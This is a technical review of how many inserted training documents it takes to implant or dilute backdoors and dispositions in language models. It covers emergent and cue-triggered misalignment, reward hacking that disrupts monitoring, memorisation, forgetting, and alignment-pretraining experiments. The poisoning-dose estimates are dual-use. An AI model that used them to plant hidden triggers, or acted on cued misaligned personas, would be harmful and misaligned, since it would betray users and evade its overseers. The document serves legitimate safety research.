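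If clean text about AI behaviour is inconsistent, it could have less effect than its volume suggests, which might help a developer who inserts documents with a consistent message. But many novels and news stories share the same plots, unlike random arithmetic errors.

Superficial features can also affect how much weight a document carries. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models learn faster from formal text with few spelling mistakes, and favour it when training texts conflict. The models seemed to rely on features that usually signal that a text agrees with most of the data, and the researchers could create new preferences by changing which features signalled this.

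If each inserted document has w times the weight of an opposing one, the predicted rate is wk/(wk + m). A weight of 5 cuts the required count to a fifth at every corpus size, which lowers n₀ but does not change α. But Li and colleagues found that the preference for formal text is stronger in larger models, so growing the model along with the corpus could hide some of the dilution.

### Which clean documents count as opposition?

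Two documents almost never contain exactly the same context, so m has to include every document that changes the model's behaviour on the test prompts through generalisation, not just those with matching passages. This number cannot be looked up in a corpus.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a likely mechanism in GPT-4o. They looked for features, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthened several features linked to nasty or sarcastic characters. The most influential, the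 "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where persona features come from. They compared the influential features in four open models with one million web documents. The closest matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fiction with no AI in it may therefore affect an AI system's disposition, for better or worse, and a larger web corpus will contain more such fiction.

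However, most clean text is probably irrelevant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, with and without unrelated chat data mixed in. Adding chat data reduced misalignment slightly at best, and the type of advice had a much larger effect.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result in a study of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to break the association between reward hacking and broader misalignment, but training on them raised the misalignment score above the baseline. When the researchers cut the documents' share of the training mix from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, filling the rest with ordinary pretraining text, the score rose slightly. The result is narrow, because one kind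 of behaviour, disrupting monitoring, accounted for the increase. Still, it suggests that ordinary text can make up 99% of the data and do very little to counteract the documents' effect.

### Dispositions tied to a cue

Backdoors and dispositions are no longer distinct if a model learns a disposition only for certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this happens readily. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked it general questions, the usual test for misalignment. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code, so a small amount of chat data appeared to have removed the problem.

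After they added a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned in the model trained on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% in the model trained on 90%. In terms of the formula, the chat examples were opposing evidence for ordinary questions but hardly at all for questions that looked like code, so the share of insecure code had little effect on the answers to code-like questions. It mattered more in GPT-4.1, where the rate rose from 31.2% to 43.3% over the same range. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell, which no simple dilution model would predict.

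The cue can be only loosely related to the training examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

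These results seem to conflict with the advice experiments, where chat data barely reduced misalignment on general questions. The difference probably depends on how easily the model can tell the harmful data from the chat data. Insecure code looks nothing like a chat, so the model can confine the bad behaviour to code. This is harder with bad medical advice, which looks much like any other answer to a user's question.

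A very small dose can give a model a set of traits that a cue triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset, originally from Betley and colleagues, containing 90 question-and-answer pairs that match details of Hitler's biography and share an unusual format, along with 3,000 other examples that are harmless. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this mixture normally identified itself as ChatGPT. Under the unusual format, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general test questions.

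Clean data also helps to keep a behaviour behind its cue, as it did in the 161 fine-tuning runs of Pallakonda and colleagues.

Alignment documents usually contain a cue, because they describe what an "AI assistant" or "AI system" does. If the model treats this cue as a separate context, the opposing evidence is only the clean text about AI, not everything people have written about lying or ambition. The required count could then be much lower, but it would probably still grow with the corpus, since a larger corpus also contains more text about AI. Filtering AI discourse out of the corpus would reduce m directly. A disposition learned this way might also fail to appear when the prompt gives little indication that the model is an AI assistant.

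### Percentages of bad fine-tuning data

Several studies have tried to find the percentage of bad examples at which broad misalignment appears. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about coding, finance, health and law. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% were incorrect. The first four results columns below show how many of about 100 answers in each field were poor or dangerous after training on obvious errors. The last column shows the percentage of the finance model's answers to questions unrelated to finance that were clearly harmful.

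| Incorrect examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 (90%) | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% |
| 4,500 (75%) | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% |
| 3,000 (50%) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% |
| 1,500 (25%) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 600 (10%) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Subtle errors in finance produced more harmful answers than obvious ones at 90% (38.9%) but fewer at 75% (5.0%). The code models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions at any proportion. The paper repeats the finance figures as the misalignment results for health, presumably by mistake, so it has no usable figures for broad misalignment from health data.

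Ouyang and colleagues put the threshold at 50% correct data, but they are less consistent about the effect of small amounts of bad data. In the abstract, they say that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically reduces performance but not moral alignment. In the results section they call the effect on both insignificant, and in the conclusion they say both drop dramatically at 10%. Their numbers support the milder version. With 10% incorrect code, 3 answers in 100 were poor or dangerous, compared with 4 for the original GPT-4o. Quality slipped in finance, where the number of answers graded excellent fell from 89 to 16, but nearly all the others were still good.

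The threshold near one half may partly result from how Ouyang and colleagues sampled answers. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable next token. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would then switch from nearly always right to nearly always wrong around the point where incorrect examples became the majority. The actual change was more gradual and skewed towards correct answers. At 75% incorrect data, between 29 and 57 answers were poor or dangerous, rather than nearly all of them. GPT-4o had already learned the correct answers, and this earlier training in effect adds to m. There are also many possible wrong answers, and the probability is divided among them.

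Wang and colleagues ran a similar sweep, also with 6,000 examples in every dataset, and in one field found mild misalignment with much less bad data. Subtly wrong health advice produced it at 25% of the dataset (1,500 examples), while insecure code took 75% (4,500). The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% (300 examples), when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment, so a sweep that measures only answers can miss the start of the change.

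Both teams fixed the total dataset size, so neither sweep separates the effect of count from the effect of share. The 25% threshold for bad health advice might mean 1,500 bad examples in a dataset of any size, or one bad example for every three good ones. To settle this, a grid would need to vary correct health advice and unrelated clean data separately, since only the correct advice directly opposes the bad advice.

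### Finite training and the order of the data

A model's disposition can change during training even when the corpus fraction stays constant. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Across all the runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment was detectable.

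In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, but was still no more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. By the end of the run, it was much more misaligned than that copy. Insecure code made up 100% of its training examples throughout, while the number of examples it had trained on grew. Dispositions may therefore need some minimum amount of training as well as a favourable ratio, and the k/(k + m) optimum is only the value that training approaches.

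Learning rate also affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they trained it with a much lower learning rate instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

The order of the data is a bigger problem for the formula. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. If order made no difference, adding 120 good examples to 6,000 bad ones would have had little effect.

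Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with cues. When they mixed chat into the insecure code, the rate of misalignment under the Python prompt remained high. Training on 10,000 chat examples afterwards reduced the rate to 0.41%, which was low but still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

These reversals may be rapid because 6,000 examples are a tiny dose compared with GPT-4o's earlier training. The corrective examples may only have to let the model return towards its old behaviour.

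### Dataset size and resistance to alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, developed this idea formally. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the actual text a high probability can also encode it in few bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter code. They then treat a model trained on several datasets as a single compressor for all of them. Its probability for any piece of text is the average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes:

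p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃)/(|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here |D₁| is the size of the first dataset and p₁ is the probability of the text within it, and likewise for the others. With two datasets that always show opposite continuations, this reduces to k/(k + m).

In their main theorem, D₁ is a large pretraining dataset, D₂ a much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a still smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. Let R be |D₁|/|D₂| and let l be |D₃|/|D₂|. The quantities γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets. As the later fine-tuning data grows,

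dγ₂/dl = Θ(R · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. The same force stretches the soft one much further. They call the effect elasticity.

The theorem only compares two rates of change, so it does not establish that alignment data should be measured as a share, even though enlarging the pretraining corpus tenfold makes the imbalance ten times greater. In the proof, both rates fall as R grows, the alignment rate as 1/R and the pretraining rate as 1/R². The theorem does not give the number of alignment documents that would keep a disposition in place.

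The proof also depends on strong assumptions. The model compresses all three datasets jointly, so the order of training has no effect, even though the result is meant to explain what happens when one stage follows another. The datasets must be independent and differ extremely in size, and their probabilities must follow Pareto distributions (which have many small values and a few very large ones) with identical parameters. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main theoretical limitation.

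The proof also has a problem with the direction of the effect. The paper defines γ so that a higher value means better compression, but interprets a higher value as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the fit to both datasets improves as fine-tuning data is added. The proof therefore supports the ratio of the two rates better than it supports the claim that alignment deteriorates, which has to rest on the paper's experiments.

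In one set of experiments, three Llama models were fine-tuned and each was saved at three points. Earlier versions were then trained on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

Another set of experiments tested how quickly further training reverses alignment. Models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Those with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. Models trained first on negative reviews also moved back quickly when given positive ones, so the effect is not specific to good behaviour.

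The most relevant test of corpus size used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned behaviour collapsed faster at first and then declined more slowly. Earlier checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, followed the same trend. This is some evidence that a fixed dose of alignment data becomes less durable as the corpus grows. But the later checkpoints had also taken more training steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more text from the effect of more training. The alignment data also came after pretraining in every case, so the experiment does not show what happens to documents mixed into the corpus from the start.

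## Forgetting and limited capacity: when a larger corpus dilutes the dose

In the frequency-matching formula, clean data dilutes a dose only if it contradicts the dose, but models also forget text that nothing in the corpus contradicts. For example, if a developer inserts an invented person's birthday a fixed number of times, a model of fixed size usually recalls it less well when the rest of the corpus is larger.

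### The same insertions in two corpora

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on web text alone and another on the same text with insertions. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs, questions and answers from standard tests, and one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases.

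Chance decided whether a given text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller datasets used fewer levels. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so the number of repetitions is close to exact. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens in both corpora:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inserted tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% |
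| Gradient steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Insertions in an average batch | 17 | 3.4 |
| Average gap between exposures, text inserted 256 times | 190 steps | 930 steps |
| Average gap between exposures, text inserted 16 times | 3,000 steps | 14,900 steps |

Wei and colleagues measured memorisation in three ways: by recording the probability the model assigned to an inserted text, by having it choose between the correct completion and false ones, and by having it write the completion itself. On nearly every test, memorisation in the 8-billion-parameter models rose more slowly with the number of repetitions when the corpus was larger.

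They conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The comparison shows that α is above 0 for this kind of text, but not that it is 1. If only the share mattered, 16 repetitions in the small corpus should have the same effect as 80 in the large one. The repetition levels are a factor of four apart, so the experiment can't test this precisely.

Model size had a large effect too. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the researchers tested how well the loss separates inserted texts from similar texts they had held back. The scores below are the chance that an inserted text has a lower loss than a held-back one, so 0.5 means no detectable memory and 1 means perfect separation:

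| Inserted text | Parameters | 1 time | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
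| Test questions | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model needed roughly a quarter as many repetitions as the smaller one to reach the same score. It has about seven times as many parameters, so if the required number of repetitions falls as N^(−γ), where N is the parameter count, γ is about 0.7 here. An 8-billion-parameter model that had never trained on the book passages scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on them, so small departures from 0.5 are noise.

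Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, confining all the insertions to one half or one quarter of each run. The finished model had not memorised the insertions when they came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter it had memorised more than a model that trained on them throughout. The count and the share were the same in all these runs, so neither was enough to predict the result.

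### What happens between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed this process step by step. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented people and places. In the main runs, the model trained on each passage ten times, once every 100 steps. They tracked the log probability of key phrases from the passages.

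Log probability jumped quickly after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. It usually didn't fall all the way back before the next exposure, so the gains accumulated. Exact repeats produced larger jumps than paraphrases but faster forgetting, and the two ended up at about the same level. Each exposure raised the log probability more in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter model.

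The jump was the same size in a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens as in one trained on 170 billion. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiment, in which the amount of earlier clean text made no visible difference. Clean text seems to weaken the effect of an exposure mainly when it comes afterward, and a larger corpus has more clean text after the exposure.

Unrelated text can cause forgetting because all text shares the same parameters. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split each change in a text's loss into contributions from different parts of the training update. One contribution is

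change in loss = −‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos φ

where Φ is the gradient of the loss on the memorised text (averaged along the step), u is the part of the update that comes from some other data, and φ is the angle between them. When the cosine is negative, learning from the other data raises the loss on the memorised text. When it is zero, the memorised text is unaffected.

Both cases occurred in Pythia models. For memorised sequences that had appeared more than five times in training, the cosine with other data turned negative at about step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. These sequences needed repetition to stay memorised. For memorised sequences that had appeared five times or fewer, the cosine stayed near zero, so they stayed memorised without repetition. But Eichin and colleagues picked the rare sequences because the final model had memorised them, and there were only 32 sequences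 in each group. The result doesn't show how often a rare text is protected in this way.

Weight decay, a standard part of training, also causes forgetting, even when no text contradicts the inserted documents. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is usually about 0.1. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used the accumulated shrinkage to calculate an upper limit on how much of an early update can remain, and found that actual forgetting is faster. With the settings that Wei and colleagues published, about three quarters of an update made halfway through training would remain at the end of the 100-billion-token run, and less than a third would remain at the end of the 500-billion-token run.

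### From forgetting to α

A simple model connects forgetting to the choice between count and share. Suppose each exposure raises a text's log probability by g, and this gain halves every h steps. If n exposures are spread evenly over a run of S steps, the total gain left at the end is about

L = g · n · (1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = S ln 2 / h

If the run is short compared with h, the fraction is close to 1 and L is approximately gn. The model has forgotten almost nothing, so only the count matters. If the run is much longer than h, the fraction is close to 1/x and L is proportional to n/S. The model then retains only recent exposures, and their number depends on how often they occur during training, which the share determines.

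The table shows the effect of a fivefold larger corpus when batch size and model size stay the same:

| Length of the original run | Count needed in the larger corpus | α over this range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 half-lives | 1.14 times as many | 0.08 |
| 1 half-life | 2.6 times as many | 0.6 |
| 10 half-lives | 5 times as many | 1 |

The same text can therefore have an α near 0 in a short run and near 1 in a long one. Chang and colleagues found that forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then slower, rather than the constant half-life this formula assumes. Old exposures should then leave more behind than the formula predicts, and the change from count to share should be more gradual. They also conjecture that a fact is never learned if the gap between exposures is longer than the time the gain from one exposure takes to vanish.

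Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions, some of them 144 times, into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model during a short early stretch of training. After another 2.5 billion or so tokens of clean data, which is the compute-efficient amount of training for this model, it still did better on the inserted questions than on new ones. After five times that amount, it did no better, even on questions it had trained on 144 times.

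Larger models forget more slowly. When Bordt and colleagues inserted questions four times at an intermediate checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further steps removed 87% of that gain. The 1-billion-parameter version forgot in almost exactly the same pattern, but about six times as fast, which is close to the ratio of the models' sizes. If h grows in proportion to model size and developers lengthen training in the same proportion, x and the required count stay the same. However, two models are weak evidence that h grows in proportion to size.

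The earlier *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) fits this only in part. It reported that memorization of a text fell over time but levelled off at a baseline above zero. The baseline was higher in larger models and hardly depended on the spacing between repetitions. If some trace is permanent, a large enough document count could overcome any amount of later clean text. But Bordt and colleagues observed complete forgetting, which suggests that such a trace can be too weak to affect a model's answers.

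### Thresholds in share and model size

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that knowledge is lost more abruptly as its share of the corpus falls than forgetting alone would lead one to expect. They mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They changed the order and wording of the sentences each time, so the model had to learn the facts rather than a fixed string. They measured the percentage of details the model completed exactly, for which guessing would give 0.44%.

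One experiment varied the share of training text that came from 320,000 biographies, using 70-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens. Accuracy was 0.4%, the same as guessing, at shares from 10% to 20%. It was 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7% at 30%, 40% at 40% and 58% at 45%. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

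Model size had a similar threshold. With the share fixed, small models learned almost none of the biographies, but above a certain size accuracy quickly rose past 60%. This threshold was higher when the share was smaller.

Longer training did not help much below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero.

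In another experiment, they held the count fixed and varied only the web text. Each of these models trained on every biography about 400 times:

| Share of biographies | Biography tokens | Web tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 87% |
| 40% | 12.8 billion | 19.2 billion | 40% |
| 20% | 12.8 billion | 51.2 billion | 0.5% |

The web text contains no information about these invented people, yet using sixteen times as much of it erased the effect of the same dose. Halving or doubling the batch size made little difference. Gu and colleagues infer that the effect depends on how often a biography appears per training token, not per gradient step.

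They also measured how much training the model needed to reach 40% accuracy. For shares between 30% and 55%, they fitted a power law in which the required training is proportional to the share to the power −3.84. The number of exposures is the share times the amount of training, so it is proportional to the share to the power −2.84, which gives an α of about 0.74. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as much training as the power law predicts, so α was closer to 1 there.

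### Where a model spends its capacity

The model in these experiments was large enough to hold the biographies. The five details have 33,600, 200, 300, 100 and 263 possible values, so storing them takes about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 70-million-parameter model could store 140 million bits, roughly ten times what the biographies require.

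Their explanation is that training puts capacity where it lowers the loss most. Let r be the share of biographies and p the frequency with which a particular fact comes up within them. Storing one more bit about that fact lowers the average loss by rp. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by (1 − r)w(M), where M is the model's capacity and w(M) is the value of the next most useful thing to learn from the web. The fact is worth storing only if

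r/(1 − r) > w(M)/p

For shares of 20%, 40% and 80%, the left side is 0.25, 0.67 and 4. The right side doesn't change, because the model and the biographies are the same. In the fixed-count experiment, the threshold evidently lay between 0.25 and 0.67. At a share of 20%, each bit of capacity used to store a birthday would have worsened the model's predictions of web text more than it improved its predictions of the biographies.

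A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so w(M) is smaller and rarer facts become worthwhile. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A·M^(−b), then w(M) is its slope, A·b·M^(−b−1). The lowest frequency at which the model learns a fact, f, then follows

f ∝ M^(−(b+1))

Gu and colleagues measured b as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they mixed in 10,000 biographies at very different frequencies and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size could learn them. The observed exponent was 1.152. They found a roughly similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models for facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a stand-in for frequency, though the slope varied between families.

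Corpus size does not appear in this formula, so for a model of fixed size, the required frequency f is the same for a corpus of any size. The required count is f times the size of the corpus, so α is 1. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the theory implies a nearly constant count, which changes as M^(1 − 1.152), or M^(−0.152). A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 30% fewer exposures to each fact.

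The theory describes an ideal learner that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity. It leaves out forgetting, the order of the data and the number of exposures needed to learn something. The experiments don't fully separate capacity from forgetting, because lowering the share also puts more web text between exposures.

### Model growth as an explanation for the constant count

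These results seem hard to reconcile with the near-constant count in the poisoning experiments. The best-supported part of the explanation is that the larger corpora were also used to train larger models.

Bordt and colleagues tested both situations in one study. When they kept the model at 124 million parameters, dilution was strong. Inserting each question 12 times raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice the compute-efficient amount of training, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. They then let the model and corpus grow together:

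| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy on new questions | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The gain from 12 repetitions rose from 15 to 30 points while the corpus grew thirteenfold. From these runs alone, a fixed count seems to work at least as well in a larger corpus.

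The other estimates of the effect of model size lead to the same conclusion. If α is 1 at fixed model size, the γ of about 0.7 from Wei and colleagues' repetition scores implies that the required count would rise about two and a half times from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Under the same assumption, the exponent from Gu and colleagues implies that it would fall by more than a third. Souly and colleagues tested so few doses that they could easily have missed either change.

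However, model growth can't be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues varied the corpus fourfold at fixed model size, the threshold stayed between 100 and 250 documents, which puts α below about 0.66. Their fine-tuning runs are stronger evidence, since fine-tuning the same model on a hundred times as much data barely changed the required count. Something about the backdoors, or the length of the runs, must also have protected the backdoors.

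Run length is a plausible explanation. The fixed-size pretraining runs stopped at twice the compute-efficient amount of data. Bordt and colleagues still found clear effects of inserted questions at that point, and the effects disappeared completely only much later. The 500-billion-token corpus in *Hubble* was about 3.7 times the compute-efficient amount for the larger model and 22 times for the smaller one. Many developers now train on well over ten times that amount, where the constant count for pretraining backdoors is untested.

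### Other explanations

A backdoor may resist dilution because the model has only one simple pattern to learn, and each of the 250 gibberish documents repeated it. In *Hubble*, thousands of texts each had their own content to memorise. Models trained on the inserted biographies also gave a higher probability to held-out biographies in the same format, which suggests that models do pool what inserted documents have in common.

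But simple patterns can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues mixed in worked examples of finding the slope of a line, and of finding the largest of 30 numbers. The models learned general procedures, since almost all the test problems were new to them, but they learned almost nothing when the examples' share of the training data or the model's size was below a certain level. Clean data can therefore dilute general procedures as well as verbatim memory. It is reasonable to conjecture that clean data dilutes a one-rule backdoor less than a fact, but none of these studies tests this directly.

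The number of exposures only partly explains whether a behaviour survives dilution, and even hundreds of exposures don't protect it by themselves. In the larger *Hubble* corpus, 256 exposures were enough for perfect scores in both models, while scores after 16 were well short of perfect, so dilution would be easier to see at low counts. Yet 3,000 exposures had no effect in the small model of Gu and colleagues, and fewer than 100 were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo.

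A measure that reaches its maximum can hide dilution, and this probably affected some comparisons. Wei and colleagues found that four repetitions of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, whereas exact recall improved only with 16 or more. In the gibberish experiment, every model trained on 250 documents far exceeded the pass mark, so some weakening could have gone unnoticed. But the fine-tuning curves for different dataset sizes also nearly coincided at intermediate success rates, where a difference could have shown. Exact scoring didn't create the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, because they also appeared in the loss on biographies.

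Another possibility is that updates from clean text are nearly orthogonal to the parameters' response to the trigger, because clean text never contains it. Eichin and colleagues found this geometry for the rare sequences that Pythia kept, but nobody has measured it for a backdoor. Any such protection would be incomplete, since the success rate of the Pythia backdoor fell during later clean training.

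### Two separate requirements

These findings would be consistent if a model needed enough exposures to learn a behaviour and frequent enough exposures to retain it. The first requirement is a count and the second, for a model of fixed size, is a fraction of the corpus. Whichever is harder to meet would determine whether the count or the fraction appears to matter.

A rough calculation suggests that, in the poisoning experiments, getting enough exposures was harder than getting them often enough. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each one appeared about once every 107 million tokens. Using the exponent they observed, the longest workable gap between exposures would be about 1.3 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 44 billion for a 13-billion-parameter model. In Souly and colleagues' runs with 250 documents, the gaps were only 48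 million and 1 billion tokens, respectively. Even 100 documents appeared more than ten times as often as the calculation requires, so that dose probably failed because there were too few exposures.

On these numbers, 250 documents would start to become too sparse for the 600-million-parameter model at a little over 300 billion tokens, about 26 times its compute-efficient corpus. This is conjecture, because it extrapolates a long way from small models and treats a trigger as if it were a fact about an invented person. Training a model of that size on several hundred billion tokens with the same 250 documents would test it.

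## What alignment-data experiments show about dispositions

Measuring α for a disposition would require a grid that varies alignment documents and clean text independently, and none of the experiments below has one. Still, several teams have trained models on alignment documents and varied the number of documents or when they appeared in training.

### Millions of documents about AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues had language models write documents for 2,671 of the 4,174 scenarios in their test. Each document described an AI system choosing the aligned action in a similar situation and gave the system's reasons for avoiding the alternative. The formats included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Tice and colleagues used the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, to test whether the effect generalised.

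The main run included these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining. On scenarios with matching documents, the resulting base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline. On scenarios without matching documents, it did so 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the baseline, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The team also tried removing text instead of adding it. They used a blocklist to flag text that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other web text. This lowered the misalignment rate to 31%, a much smaller improvement than adding text produced.

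All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The table gives misalignment rates on the scenarios with matching documents:

| Treatment | Synthetic tokens | Share of the stage | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI filtered out | none | 0% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
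| Documents throughout training | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Documents in midtraining only | 500 million | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Documents in continued pretraining only | 500 million | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Filtering the corpus made the same dose of added documents more effective in the base models, where the rate fell from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, however, the filtered model was slightly worse than the unfiltered one (15.6% against 13.2%). The base-model result is what one would expect if clean text about AI is the main evidence against the documents, because filtering removes that text.

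Models trained on the documents were somewhat less capable. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks were 49% for the baseline, 45% with documents throughout training and 47% in both late runs. The model with documents throughout training scored 74% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 85% for the baseline, but matched the baseline at following instructions. Each treatment had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

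The project's 14.9 million synthetic documents, aligned and misaligned together, contain about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 tokens each. The 500 million tokens in each late run are therefore about 680,000 documents. They make up 0.09% of everything the base model trained on, but they number 2,700 times the 250 documents that implanted the gibberish backdoor. These runs could not show whether 250 documents, or 50,000, would have been enough to change this disposition.

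Fewer synthetic documents might have had a similar effect. The team tested the models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining, and most had reached roughly their final misalignment rate early in the stage. In the midtraining-only run, the first test came after about 114,000 synthetic documents. But the learning rate and the rest of the data mix also changed when midtraining began, so the synthetic documents may not account for all of the early shift in misalignment.

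The 680,000 documents average about 255 for each of the 2,671 scenarios. The similarity to the backdoor figure is probably a coincidence. Scenarios with no documents improved almost as much as the others, so the model must have combined what it learned across scenarios.

### A tenth of the documents, placed late

Before post-training, the midtraining-only and continued-pretraining runs both had lower misalignment than the run with documents throughout training, which used eleven times as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, only the continued-pretraining run did about as well as the run with documents throughout. The midtraining-only run kept about half of the improvement. The gap was smaller when a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Misalignment rates were then 9.3% for documents throughout training, 13.8% for midtraining only and 9.4% for continued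 pretraining.

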